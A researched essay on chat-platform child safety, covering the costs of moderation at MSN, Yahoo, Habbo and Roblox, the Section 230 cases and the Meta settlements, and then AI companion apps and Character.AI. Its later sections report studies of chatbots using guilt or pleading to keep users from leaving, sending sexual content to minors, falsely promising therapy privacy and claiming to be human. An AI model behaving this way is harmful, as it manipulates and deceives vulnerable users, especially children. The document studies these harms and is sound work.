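When Microsoft closed MSN's free chat rooms, it said on its British site that it wanted to protect users from spam and children from inappropriate communication. Its rivals said it was presenting a commercial decision as child protection, and Joe Wilcox, an analyst at Jupiter Research, agreed. According to InternetNews, whose parent company also owned Jupiter, Wilcox thought Microsoft wanted to get rid of unprofitable services and had long been turning free MSN services into paid ones.

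The rooms Microsoft kept suggest that both motives were real. It kept unmoderated rooms only where it could charge a monthly fee, which looks like a business decision. But it also kept some free moderated rooms, which a company that only wanted to save money would probably have closed.

Microsoft also wanted its chat room users to move to MSN Messenger, which had 22 million users in Europe and 100 million worldwide. It could then keep them without paying anyone to monitor public rooms. Wilcox was inferring a motive without inside evidence, but Microsoft would presumably have found it much harder to agree to end free chat if chat had made money.

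Moderation is hard to fund on any free service because its cost grows with the amount of chat, while each user brings in little revenue. In 1996, Disney decided that hiring enough moderators to meet its own standard would cost too much. Reading every line on Habbo would have cost more than the entire income of its operator, Sulake.

### Advertisers and investors

Yahoo's chat rooms were free and carried advertising. After the Houston station KPRC reported on men seeking children in the rooms, companies including Pepsi and the insurer State Farm withdrew their advertisements. Yahoo then closed its user-created rooms but wouldn't say why, so nobody outside the company knows how much the advertisers' withdrawal influenced the decision compared with KPRC's report.

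Advertisers can put pressure on a website quickly because they can leave within a day and buy space elsewhere. But they respond to what the public has seen. Yahoo's own directory listed the chat rooms before KPRC reported on them, and the advertisers stayed until the report.

Habbo's investors also left quickly. Balderton Capital, which owned 13% of Sulake, withdrew before Channel 4 News broadcast its investigation in June 2012. Balderton said information it had received a week earlier "profoundly shocked us", according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Habbo investors dump shares over grooming investigation*, which took the statement from The Kernel, a technology news site. The venture capital firm 3i, which owned 16%, gave up its shares and its seat on Sulake's board after the broadcast, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Habbo's main investor withdraws finance*.

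Balderton had been an investor for more than eight years and said it knew this kind of business well. Yet Channel 4's undercover producer met strangers asking for a webcam within about two minutes on Habbo. In Balderton's defence, outside bodies had praised the site. Sulake's chief executive pointed out that a 2011 European Commission report had rated it among the safest social networks and a British police child-protection unit had commended it.

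Balderton learned of the harm and the coming broadcast at about the same time, so its departure is poor evidence that it would have left over the harm alone. An unnamed source told The Kernel that leaving was "cowardly" and compared Sulake to eBay, which nobody blames for every dishonest seller. The comparison is weak because eBay's customers are mostly adults. But the criticism of leaving has some force, because an investor with a board seat loses the ability to push for more moderators when it leaves.

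### What stronger protection cost Roblox

Roblox is the best case for measuring what safety costs, because it reports its results quarterly and introduced a strict measure on a known date. Since January 2026, its players have had to pass an age check to chat. In October 2025, the company warned investors that the new rules might reduce activity in the short term, and that both safety features and comparisons with an exceptional year would affect growth in 2026 (Sherwood News, 2025).

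The figures to watch are daily users and bookings, which are roughly what players spend on virtual currency in a period.

| Quarter | Daily users | Change on the year | Bookings | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 151.5m | +70% | $1.92bn | +70% |
| January–March 2026 | 132m | +35% | $1.73bn | +43% |
| April–June 2026 | 123m | +10% | $1.56bn | +8% |
| July–September 2026 | 138m | −9% | $1.7bn | −12% |

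The last row shows Roblox's first year-on-year fall in daily users and its worst fall in bookings (TSOH Investment Research, *Roblox*, 2026). Its shares dropped 19% in after-hours trading, even though the results beat the company's forecast (Mobilegamer.biz, *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls*, 2026). Mobilegamer.biz gives three causes: the fading of 2025's hit games, safety measures that reduced activity, and a change in how Roblox recommends games. It does not say how much each contributed.

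Roblox blamed age checks most clearly in the spring. It wrote in its *Q1 2026 Earnings Shareholder Letter* (2026) that the checks had cut off chat for players who hadn't completed one, "diluted" chat for those who had, and slowed sign-ups, all by more than it expected.

Chat was diluted because two players could talk only if both had passed the age check. By the end of March, 51% of daily users had passed. If they were spread evenly across games, the chance that any two players in a game could chat was about 26% (51% of 51%), before limits on talking across age groups reduced it further. At the 64% Roblox reached by the end of September, the chance is 41%, and at its long-term goal of 90% it would be 81%. The real figures are probably higher, because keen players are more likely to take the check and friends tend to play together. Even so, players who complied lost many of the people they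 used to talk to, and regain them only as others comply.

Roblox cut its 2026 bookings forecast from $8.28–8.55 billion to $7.33–7.60 billion. Its shares fell almost 22% before the market opened (Quartz, 2026). Managers told investors on a call that they had not fully understood how the checks would affect the platform (quoted in MBI Deep Dives, *Roblox 1Q'26*, 2026).

Two hit games, *Grow a Garden* and *Steal a Brainrot*, brought in enormous numbers of players in the summer of 2025, so any ordinary year would look poor by comparison. Bookings for July to September 2026 were still about 50% higher than in the same months of 2024, or roughly 22% growth a year.

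In April 2026 Roblox changed its recommendations to favour games that keep players coming back over a month, even if they earn less at first. By July it was blaming this change, and players moving away from 2025's hits, for a fall in what young players in the United States and Canada spent per hour. Its *Q2 2026 Earnings Shareholder Letter* (2026) did not list age checks among the causes, although Roblox admitted there that chat had not recovered to its earlier level.

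The drop in users explains about three-quarters of the autumn drop in bookings, and lower spending per user explains the rest. Age checks and games losing popularity can both reduce the number of users, so this split doesn't show how much each contributed. Roblox could separate the two effects by comparing similar countries where the checks began at different times, but neither letter includes such a comparison.

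The cut in the spring forecast is therefore the best available estimate of the cost of age checks. Between the midpoints of the two ranges, the cut is about $950 million, or 11% of what Roblox had expected for the year. This estimate could be too low, because the earlier forecast already allowed for some loss. It could also be too high, because Roblox was about to run experiments with its recommendations and expected them to reduce bookings, and because managers may prefer to tell investors that child safety slowed growth. The lost profit is smaller than the lost bookings, since about a quarter of bookings goes to the people who make the games and some goes to payment fees.

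Roblox's direct spending on safety was probably smaller than the bookings it expected to lose. The company reports that spending in a category with servers and other infrastructure, which cost $236 million in the second quarter, about $83 million more than a year earlier. Even if the whole increase had gone to safety and had continued at that rate all year, it would have equaled about a third of the expected loss in bookings. For a service that depends on people playing together, protecting children seems to reduce revenue mainly by reducing conversation between players.

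Roblox is trying to win some of them back. In July it launched Quick Words, a menu chat much like Toontown's. Players were soon sending more than five million Quick Words messages a day, under a thousandth of the 6.1 billion ordinary messages Roblox has reported. The company also believes many friends who play together talk on outside services that may not meet its safety standards. That would be displacement, though Roblox said this while promoting its own plans for voice and video calls.

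Roblox may also recover some of the money by identifying its adult users, since American adults spend over 50% more than children on the platform. It already uses age data to choose which games to recommend, and it pays developers a larger share of what age-checked American adults spend.

### Why doing nothing used to be cheap

For most of the period since the 1990s, an American company took little legal risk by not making its chat safer. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, bars treating an online service as the publisher of what its users write. Someone libelled on a website can therefore usually sue only the person who wrote the post, whereas someone libelled on a newspaper's letters page can also sue the newspaper.

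Congress intended Section 230 to encourage moderation. In 1995 a New York court had held Prodigy, an early online service, responsible for users' posts partly because it screened some of them, which made it legally safer to screen nothing. Section 230 removed that risk and protected companies that took down offensive material in good faith. But courts read the law so broadly that companies were usually just as protected from lawsuits if they moderated badly or not at all. In 1997 an appeals court ruled in *Zeran v. America Online* that the protection applied even after a victim had told the service about a post.

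Courts soon applied the same reasoning to children. In 2001 Florida's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 against a mother who said AOL had let a man use its chat rooms to market sexual images of her 11-year-old son. In 2008 a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit against MySpace. A 13-year-old girl in Texas had given her age as 18, so the site's protections for younger users didn't apply to her, and a 19-year-old she met through the site allegedly assaulted her. Her family argued that MySpace should have checked ages, but the court treated this as a claim against the company for publishing its users' messages. After that, companies had little reason to fear that relying on an age gate would cost them money in court.

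Defenders of Section 230 argue that without it, one missed message among millions could ruin a small company, so many services would close or block nearly everything. Given the volume of messages, this is a serious argument against holding companies liable for what users write. It is weaker as a defence of choices companies make themselves, such as which users they introduce to each other.

Lawyers for victims have increasingly built their cases on that distinction, but American law on it is still unsettled. In 2022 a federal judge in Oregon let A.M.'s suit against Omegle go ahead because it challenged the site's design, which paired children with adults. Omegle could have fixed that without reading any messages. But in 2025 an appeals court rejected a suit by a boy who had joined Grindr, a dating app for adults, at 15 by giving a false age.

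Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions or government enforcement of COPPA. State attorneys general have also sued companies over the design of their products and the promises the companies made to parents.

### What doing nothing has begun to cost

These state cases now bring in real sums, though Roblox's settlements have been small beside its bookings. In April 2026 it settled with three attorneys general for about A$53.7 million in all, according to ChannelNews' *Roblox Tightens Safety Rules As User Growth Slows And Forecast Cut*. Two later settlements show what the states get:

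- Mississippi's, in June, is worth $14 million, of which $5 million is penalties and $9 million pays for digital literacy teaching. Roblox must check ages, improve its detection of grooming and keep chat unencrypted so that police can investigate, according to KSTE's *Mississippi AG Settles With Roblox for $14 Million* (2026).
- Kansas's, in September, gives the attorney general's office $9.8 million over three years, with another $500,000 for a public campaign. KSL's *Roblox to pay Kansas AG's office $10M* reports that Roblox will owe a further $10 million if it breaks the terms.

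Roblox recorded $91 million in legal settlement expenses for the first half of 2026, about a tenth of the bookings it expected to lose that year. Its settlements with Kansas and Mississippi, which each have about three million people, came to roughly $3.40 and $4.70 per resident. If every state settled at those rates, the total would be between $1.2 billion and $1.6 billion. On these figures alone, paying the states would cost Roblox less than protecting children, because it would pay the settlements once but could lose bookings to age checks every year.

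Roblox can't choose between paying settlements and protecting children, because the settlements also require the protections. It can no longer drop age checks in Mississippi, even if bookings keep falling. The settlements also don't protect it from other plaintiffs or from Congress. In August a Senate subcommittee opened an investigation, and Hawley and Durbin (2026) told the company that police had arrested numerous people over the past decade for serious crimes against children they had met through Roblox.

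Meta's costs are far larger. In New Mexico, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. At $5,000 per violation, the maximum according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026), the penalty came to $375 million. After a second trial, which Judge Biedscheid decided without a jury, Meta owed a further $567 million to deal with the harm. The total of $942 million is about six days of its 2025 profit of around $60 billion. Its shares fell by less than half a percent, WNYC reported.

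Complying with the judge's order may cost Meta more than the money it has to pay. Besides the rules on reports and offenders' accounts, the order requires age assurance, tighter limits on contact between adults and minors, and a cap of 90 hours a month on minors' use of Facebook and Instagram. Cibola Citizen's *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Pay $942 Million, Overhaul Youth Protections* reports that the judge declined to regulate Meta's algorithms directly or to make everyone prove their age with an identity document.

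In April Meta said it would have to leave New Mexico if the court ordered age verification, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta's Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). The state's attorney general replied that Meta had the technology but wasn't willing to use it. COPPA does create a difficulty, however, because the court can't order Meta to ask children under 13 for personal data, even to find out that they are under 13, PBS reports.

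On 26 August 2026 Meta settled with nearly all the other states. It will pay up to $18 billion over ten years, including up to $16.7 billion to resolve a case then on trial in Oakland, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (2026), from the Maryland Attorney General's office, puts the multistate part at up to $17.1 billion. State officials said the proposed settlement needed a court's approval, and two days later China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026) reported that a federal judge had approved the main settlement.

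The states' claims were mostly about compulsive use, misleading the public and collecting data from children under 13, so the settlement is only indirectly about grooming. But the data-collection claim directly concerns the old age gate, because it treats a company as responsible for young children even though its own rules exclude them.

Spread evenly over ten years, $18 billion would be $1.8 billion a year, or about 3% of Meta's 2025 profit. Losing could have cost as much as $200 billion, according to *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026). Meta also agreed to block minors' feeds at night, strengthen its age checks and limit minors to two hours a day. The time limit directly reduces engagement, the time and activity that Meta sells to advertisers.

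Investors reacted far more calmly to Meta's New Mexico penalty than to Roblox's news about age checks. The comparison is rough because the two companies differ greatly in size and traders may have expected the New Mexico ruling. Still, a manager watching the share price in 2026 would have had more reason to fear a safety measure that slowed growth than a court penalty for lacking safety measures.

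### Did companies act because they knew?

Several companies knew about the problems well before they acted. Yahoo's directory listed the rooms that KPRC later reported on. Habbo's owner had heard complaints from the time the British site opened, but muted chat only after Channel 4 News had investigated the site. Meta had internal documents from 2019 and 2020 on how its recommendations connected groomers with teenagers. EPIC, an American privacy group, notes that the states relied heavily on Meta's own research, which they obtained through the courts. Meta's managers already knew what the research contained, but by 2026 judges and juries could read it too.

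This pattern suggests that publicity and liability usually led companies to act when knowing about a problem had not. It can't prove this, because companies that quietly made improvements early and prevented harm would rarely have made the news or left a public record.

Some companies did act before they were forced to. Virgin.net closed its chat rooms two years before Microsoft. Disney kept free typing out of Toontown at the start, even though this made chat duller. Roblox began running Sentinel, its system for detecting grooming, in late 2024, well before its 2026 settlements. It required age checks worldwide in January 2026, after telling investors they would probably slow growth. No court had ordered the checks, but several states were already suing Roblox by then, so they are a less clear example.

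Money made some of these decisions easier. Chat was probably a minor part of an internet provider's business, so Virgin.net gave up little. Toontown and Club Penguin sold memberships that parents paid for, so a reputation for safety helped sell them. A free service that earns money from advertising or from purchases by its young users gains much less from reassuring parents. Children left the paid worlds for the free ones.

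Competition also makes it expensive to adopt a restriction first, because users who dislike it can move to a service without it. Meta's settlement addresses this by tying its two-hour limit to what competitors do. The limit binds Meta for up to five years, but if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopt similar rules, it falls to one hour and lasts for ten years. Roblox also has an interest in other companies adopting similar restrictions. Its managers told investors in April that they expected other businesses, including AI chatbot companies, to adopt age checks, according to a transcript published by Stock Alarm.

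## Does the comparison hold when the other party is a machine?

Earlier chat platforms designed their filters, age checks, moderation and report buttons on the assumption that a child was talking to another person. With an AI companion, software writes the replies. Some of the old failures never depended on who was replying, so they recur almost unchanged. Others mostly disappear, and new ones take their place.

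### Failures that carry over

Children still use services whose rules exclude them. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026) studied 3,363 American children and teenagers who used chatbots and whose parents had installed Aura, a monitoring app that can record what a child types. Of the 3,136 whose age the researchers knew, 818, or about a quarter, were under 13, the usual minimum age for the most popular chatbots. Some of these children probably had permission, and some of the typing may have come from an adult sharing the device.

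Companion apps give children the same incentive to lie about their age that Facebook did. A child who passes for an adult escapes the app's restrictions on minors and, unlike on Roblox, doesn't lose contact with friends.

Word filters still miss gradual harm, as McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues point out in *Invisible No More* (2026), a British report on chatbots and violence against women and girls. Role-play makes filtering harder, because a line about despair may be part of the story or a sign that the child needs help.

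A child also has to recognise harm before reporting it. Children are worse at noticing gradual manipulation and more willing to trust software that responds sociably, according to research cited in *CAREBench*, a test of how AI models handle risks to children (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026).

Finally, income still depends on how much time users spend. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which reward longer use, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with general ones such as ChatGPT.

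### What changes without a stranger

Protection is easier in a companion chat because there is no adult at the other end using a false profile to find a child to meet or abuse. Age checks only need to catch children posing as adults, since an adult posing as a child reaches only a chatbot. Human intent isn't entirely absent, though, because people write many of the characters on services such as Character.AI. Banning an offender protects the children he would have approached next, whereas a fault in a model, or its correction, affects every child who uses it.

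The company's control over half the conversation also makes protection easier. Roblox can only block or rewrite what a player has typed, but an AI company can train its model to reply differently. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues gave seven leading models 500 prompts, some written as if by a troubled child and others as if by someone trying to exploit one. A panel of AI judges, calibrated against the opinions of parents and a clinical psychologist, rated between 2% and 58% of the responses unacceptable, depending on the model. That wide gap suggests that much depends on developers' choices. But the test covers single replies, so a model with a good score could still behave badly over weeks of conversation, and nobody at the company reads a reply before a child does.

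Software can check the conversation, though. The operator receives every message because the model needs it to produce an answer, so encryption can't hide the conversation from the company as it does on WhatsApp. The volume is also manageable. Character.AI was handling about 20,000 queries a second, according to a figure Fang and colleagues cite. That is about 1.7 billion a day, less than a third of the number of chat messages Roblox already filters daily.

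False alarms also do less harm with a chatbot and should make up a smaller share of flags. A filter that wrongly stops a player's message silences a child, but if it wrongly stops a chatbot's reply, the model can generate another. Maheux and colleagues found sexual role-play in 15% of their records, each of which covers one child's use of one app on one day. Fewer than 1% of the flags from the detector in the earlier example were right, because harm was so rare. At a rate of 15%, about 94% would be right. The company would first have to know which accounts belong to children, which again raises the problem of determining users' ages.

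Companies don't necessarily use this advantage. McGlynn and colleagues examined the public documents for ChatGPT and for Replika, a companion app, and found no description of a method for recognising that a user wants a sexual or distressing conversation to stop. The companies may have an unpublished method.

Children are harder to protect when no other users are present. On Habbo, a bystander in a public room could report what was happening, even if many didn't. A chatbot conversation is private from the first message, so the company is usually the only possible witness, and a parent finds out by looking at the child's device. Having no other users can also put a service outside Britain's Online Safety Act. Ofcom says the Act does not cover a chatbot that lets people talk only to the bot, searches no other websites and can't generate pornography.

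AI companions may also cause harms that the old safeguards weren't designed to catch. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts by parents and teenagers, uses a list of risks that includes excessive trust, manipulation, dependence and compulsive use as well as sexual talk. Dependence is harder to protect against because it involves no banned word and no obvious moment for a moderator to step in. Encouragement of self-harm is easier to search for, and Club Penguin's moderators were already finding children who were thinking about suicide. But a companion company has to check whether its own product is making a child's trouble worse, as well as look for children in trouble.

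### Is it grooming?

Some parents who found these conversations assumed that a person had written them. MindSite News' *A Pediatrician's Warning* (2026) reports a case from Alex Hartman, an American paediatrician, in which a family's router kept flagging explicit material on their 12-year-old daughter's school laptop. "Somebody was grooming her, like a pedophile," the father told Hartman. The parents took the laptop to the school, where the principal told them not to worry, because it was a chatbot.

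The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes another mother who was sure an adult predator had written to her daughter on Character.AI. A detective told her that the police wanted to act but couldn't because there was no real person to pursue.

Set beside the usual steps of grooming, a companion's behaviour matches some closely and others not at all.

| Step | Human offender | AI companion |
|---|---|---|
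| Finding a child | Searches, often behind a false profile | The child opens the app |
| Winning trust | Compliments, gifts and constant attention | Compliments and constant availability |
| Moving to a private channel | Persuades the child to change services | The conversation is already private |
| Sexual demands | Sexual talk, requests for images, sometimes a meeting | Sexual talk in some conversations, but no meeting |
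| Secrecy | Requests for silence, or threats | Some replies discourage confiding in family |

Hartman relies on this resemblance. He argues that the products are designed to create frequent contact and dependence through flattery, sexual content and encouragement to keep the relationship private, and he calls chatbots "active perpetrators, not passive hosts of content". *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), by the campaign group ParentsTogether Action, also applies the word grooming to Character.AI's bots. According to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Meta’s AI Chatbot*, Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell died by suicide after using Character.AI, told the Senate that its makers had designed chatbots to "love bomb" users. McGlynn and colleagues more cautiously say that excessive early affection, isolation and pressure not to leave resemble patterns of grooming when a chatbot directs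 them at children.

The usual definition weighs against the comparison because it requires an offender who intends abuse. *Child sexual exploitation and abuse*, a review of policy and law, names the offender's sexual gratification as a primary motive for exploitation, and a chatbot has no such motive. EPIC objects more generally to treating generative AI as if it had intentions. It cites a mother who asked ChatGPT to explain its part in her son's delusions and received what looked like a confession. EPIC attributes this response to the model reproducing the language people use when they analyse mistakes.

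*An analysis of Child Sexual Grooming Legislation in the United States* separates grooming, which takes time, from solicitation, which can happen once. The lawyer Meetali Jain told McGlynn and colleagues that some Character.AI characters turned a conversation sexual within seconds. If so, their behavior is closer to human solicitation than to grooming.

The critics are right about the definition, because nobody has shown that a chatbot builds trust in order to abuse. The company does gain, but in users' time and money. A company that knew its product was treating children this way and left it running for the income would be doing something seriously wrong, though different from what a groomer does. Calling it grooming also encourages people to look for a predator, as the two families did, when the decisions that matter are about how to train and test a model.

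But the objection doesn't excuse the companies. Forty-four American attorneys general warned in August 2025 that conduct unlawful for humans is "not excusable simply because it is done by a machine", according to CHILD USA, a group that works on child protection law. Criminal law doesn't yet follow that principle everywhere. In England, only a person aged 18 or over can commit the offence of sexual communication with a child, as McGlynn and colleagues explain. Other offences require a guilty mind, which a prosecutor would generally have to prove in someone senior enough to represent the company.

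### What happens when users say goodbye

The best evidence on manipulation comes from De Freitas and colleagues, who tested six companion apps for a Harvard Business School working paper. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies and marked those that used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user from leaving.

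Such replies followed 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and is run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The much-quoted average of 37% leaves Flourish out; including it lowers the average to 31%. One app isn't enough to prove that a different business model was the reason, but it shows that a companion app can let users leave without such replies.

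The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They asked 1,161 American adults, with an average age of 42, to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six randomly chosen replies and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
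| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| A pretend grab of the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than a polite farewell did, but the longest average delay was just over a minute and a half. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave, and more than 40% were polite about it. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to give up the app, so a company that uses them may lose customers.

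De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some platforms actively exploit the moment when users say goodbye, but their test of the apps can't establish that anyone designed the replies to do this. More than half of the manipulative replies they found either expressed surprise that the user was leaving so soon or pleaded that the chatbot needed the user, yet these were the least effective at keeping users in the experiment. If companies had tuned their chatbots to keep users, one would expect the most effective replies to be the most common. The models may be imitating needy characters in fiction, although the companies still chose to release them.

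The experiments included no minors. Children might find a plea harder to refuse, or they might close the app without saying goodbye, as most users did in the ordinary conversations the researchers examined.

### Loneliness and dependence among adults

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a four-week trial with 981 adults whose average age was about 40. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two kinds of voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

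Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people at the end of the trial, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. Voice users did slightly better than text users, but the advantage faded with heavy use. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than free conversation.

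The researchers randomly assigned the type of chat, but participants chose how much to chat beyond the required minimum. People whose lives were getting worse may have turned to the chatbot more, so the trial can't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial didn't include a group without a chatbot, which might have shown the same drop. Most participants had never used a companion app, and the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, so the results are weak evidence about people who give up sleep to keep talking.

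*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), another study of adults, did have a comparison group. Over seven days, loneliness fell after each session with a companion. It also fell over the week in the comparison group, but companion users were less lonely after their sessions on most days. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a companion may well bring relief in the evening and still be a poor habit over a year.

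Surveys of adults are similarly mixed. A large Japanese study found that companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among lonely people, but other research links intensive use and weak human support to lower well-being, according to *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found that companion users were less lonely than non-users, but that the more dependent users were lonelier. These surveys can't establish whether using a companion changed how lonely people were or whether lonely people were more likely to start using one.

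Users can become strongly attached to AI companions. In research cited by *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), active Replika users rated their companion as closer and more supportive than a close friend. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, describes the evidence that companions ease loneliness as emerging. It considers harms such as dependence documented for some groups, but nobody has measured how common they are in the population.

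### What is known about minors

Evidence on children is newer and mostly descriptive. Maheux and colleagues analysed 42,355 daily records from children, covering January to September 2025. A language model sorted the typed text into themes, and people checked samples of its work. The most common use by far was as a tool, for tasks such as homework, in 62% of records. Violence and sexual role-play each appeared in 15%, and romantic role-play in 8%.

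Troublingly, sexual role-play was more common among younger children. It appeared in 11% to 19% of records for children under 12, depending on their age, while sexual or romantic role-play appeared in 2% to 8% of records at ages 16 and 17. Children typed the most on days with violence, followed by days with sexual role-play.

These figures can't show who started the sexual talk, because the app recorded only the children's side. Parents may also have installed it on a younger child's device because they were already worried, which would make younger users look worse. But children whose parents pay for monitoring may behave more cautiously than others. Some of the researchers work for Aura, which sells the app. The study did not measure effects on the children's health or friendships.

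Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) give more of the children's own view in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. They analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about relationships with chatbots that a language model had classified as likely to come from someone aged 13 to 17, and paraphrased them to protect the writers. One user responded to a chatbot's unwanted flirting by saying they were underage, but the sexual messages continued. Another had set up a character as a parent, and it kept turning the relationship sexual. Some users edited the chatbot's replies by hand to correct its behaviour. A company could treat these edits as complaints, even if the child never pressed a report button.

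Some users became attached or distressed even though they knew the companion was artificial. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, and another had a panic attack when the site was down. The researchers had searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, and nobody verified the writers' ages, so the posts show that these reactions can happen but not how often.

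The same posts also describe benefits. One user practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the confidence to tell a crush. Another tried out different pronouns with a chatbot before using them with people. Some found it easier to describe panic through a character in a story, and others valued the chance to ask for support at once instead of waiting for an appointment. In the Aura study, 15% of children had used a chatbot to prepare for a real social situation, such as telling their parents about a bad grade, and 12% had used one to seek support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness.

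Much of this comfort depends on the same features as the harm. A companion that is always available and never judges is easy to confide in, but it can also make other people seem demanding. One user wrote that it was now harder for real people to meet the user's expectations. *What Parents Can See* notes that research on benefits hasn't looked at adolescents specifically, so the evidence for companions comes from adult studies and from what young users say about themselves. That is weak support for leaving sexual content or manipulative goodbyes in place, since a child can practise a difficult conversation without either. It is a better reason not to remove access overnight. One young user said that an app had helped with their mental health until its new age limit shut them out, and several wanted limits on sexual content instead of a complete ban.

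## What happened at Character.AI?

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in 2021. They opened the site to the public in September 2022 and added phone apps in May 2023. By 2025 it had more than 20 million active users a month. In October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy, and in early December it announced a buyer. By then it had faced most of the problems that MySpace, Yahoo and Habbo faced earlier.

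### Thirteen, on the user's word

Character.AI was open to Americans aged 13 and over. Until late 2025, it asked new users for their birth date but did not verify it, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) in the state's lawsuit against the company. Facebook and MySpace had used the same age check, which children could pass by entering a false date.

Company records show that Character.AI had more than 21.6 million American accounts by 13 March 2025, including more than 2.1 million whose users had declared an age under 18. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a site that follows AI lawsuits, reports that state attorneys general cited those figures in bankruptcy court. That is about one account in ten, and the true share was probably higher. If a tenth of the 19.5 million supposedly adult accounts had belonged to minors, minors would have held about 4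 million accounts in total. Some people open several accounts, so there were fewer children than accounts.

Kentucky also alleges that the company tracked use by age group, including children under 13. That could matter under COPPA, as it did for Yelp, because the law's duties depend on what a company knows. But Kentucky sued only under state law, so its case won't settle whether Character.AI broke COPPA.

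### A hundred million characters

Users could create a character by giving it a name, a description and some sample dialogue, and other users could talk to it. By August 2025 there were more than 100 million characters. Checking each one for a minute would take one person more than 800 working years, so software had to do nearly all the checking.

Yahoo had the same problem with its user-created chat rooms, and on both platforms the worst examples were often easy to find by name. Some Character.AI characters called themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors, and the company could have started removing them by searching for those words. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board was still taking action over a character that it alleged had claimed to be a licensed doctor.

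Character.AI displayed a notice that its characters were not real, but Kentucky alleges that some of them claimed to be human. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Bryan Jones (2026) recounts that two American consumer groups found a "therapist" character that promised testers their conversation would stay private. The promise was false, because the company stored the chats. By the time Jones wrote, it was preparing to sell them with the rest of the business.

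The company also filtered what the model could write. In December 2024 it announced a separate model for users under 18, with stricter software checking both what they typed and what the characters answered. This made sensible use of the company's control over the replies. But the stricter model protected only children who had given their real age, because a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 got the adult version.

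### What testers found on children's accounts

The largest published test came from ParentsTogether Action, the campaign group that called the behavior of Character.AI's bots grooming. In 2025, its adult researchers spent 50 hours talking to 50 characters through accounts registered to children. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes.

| Type of harm recorded | Interactions |
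|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, and harm to self or others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

These numbers are not an estimate of what an ordinary child would have encountered, because the researchers were campaigning against the product, and they chose the characters, steered the conversations and decided what counted as harmful. A child who used the app to rehearse a quarrel with a friend might have seen none of this. But the result is damning as a test of the filters. As far as the company could tell, the accounts belonged to children, and the filters should have stopped sexual replies however hard a tester pushed.

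Kentucky's complaint describes several smaller tests. A reporter whose account gave an age of 16 talked to a pro-anorexia character, which encouraged extreme dieting and exercise. Researchers working with the CBS programme *60 Minutes* found a character imitating the American footballer Travis Kelce that talked with a teenage participant about taking cocaine together. When a message offering help with suicidal thoughts appeared, the researchers could click past it. In April 2025, Common Sense Media judged the risk to teenagers unacceptable.

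State investigators reached similar conclusions. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) alleges that characters exposed young users to sexual and violent material and encouraged them to take illegal drugs, commit crimes and hide content from their parents. Of these, the alleged encouragement to hide content is closest to the secrecy stage of grooming. Character.AI told *60 Minutes* that it had always put its users' safety first.

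### Two deaths

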